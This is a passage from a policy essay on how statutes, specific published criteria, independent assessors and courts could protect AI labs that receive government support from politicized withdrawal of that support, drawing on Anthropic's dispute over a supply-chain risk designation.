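Writing the terms into a statute is the most obvious protection, because a president can quickly cancel an executive order. The statute's wording also matters. Anthropic won under one procurement law and lost under another on much the same facts, depending on whether the law required a hostile motive. Steptoe adds that the D.C. Circuit resolved doubts about the statute in the government's favour because the case concerned national security. A law on support for labs should therefore state explicitly that a lab's criticism of the government, or its limits on how customers use its models, is not a reason to refuse or withdraw protection.

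Congress can also politicize conditions, and putting a condition in a statute makes it durable whether it is good or bad. The pledge against prostitution, which Congress required by statute, lasted ten years before the Supreme Court struck it down for American groups.

Published criteria help if they are specific. Biden's order listed sixteen factors for choosing tenants, but the last let officials weigh any other considerations of national defence, national security or "the public interest". The departments also had to impose the lease terms only as far as they thought appropriate. A better order would list only specific tests and require officials to give written reasons before they act. Lin could see that the case against Anthropic was thin because the government had to hand over its file, which held one memorandum with the wrong date.

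Independent judges are the hardest safeguard to build. Congress could create a technical board with members from both parties, but such boards are fragile. In January 2025 Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews surveillance programmes, leaving it too few members to act. Since 2020 the Supreme Court has also narrowed Congress's power to protect senior officials from dismissal. Dividing the judging among several bodies would be safer. Accredited assessors outside the government could run the tests, the centre could check a sample of their work, and a lab that disputed a result could ask for a second assessor.

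Courts are more independent than any of these, but they are slow. Anthropic waited almost six months after the March designation for Lin's final ruling. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. A software company can survive six months without one customer, but a lab that lost its guards might have its weights stolen in the first week, and no court could get them back.

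For that reason, the most useful clause may be one that keeps the existing protection running until a court or arbitrator has decided any dispute about the conditions. The government would give up little by agreeing to it, since officials have good reason to keep guarding the weights anyway. The clause would also take away a hostile official's most effective threat, and with it some of the pressure that supporters of safety conditions hoped to apply.
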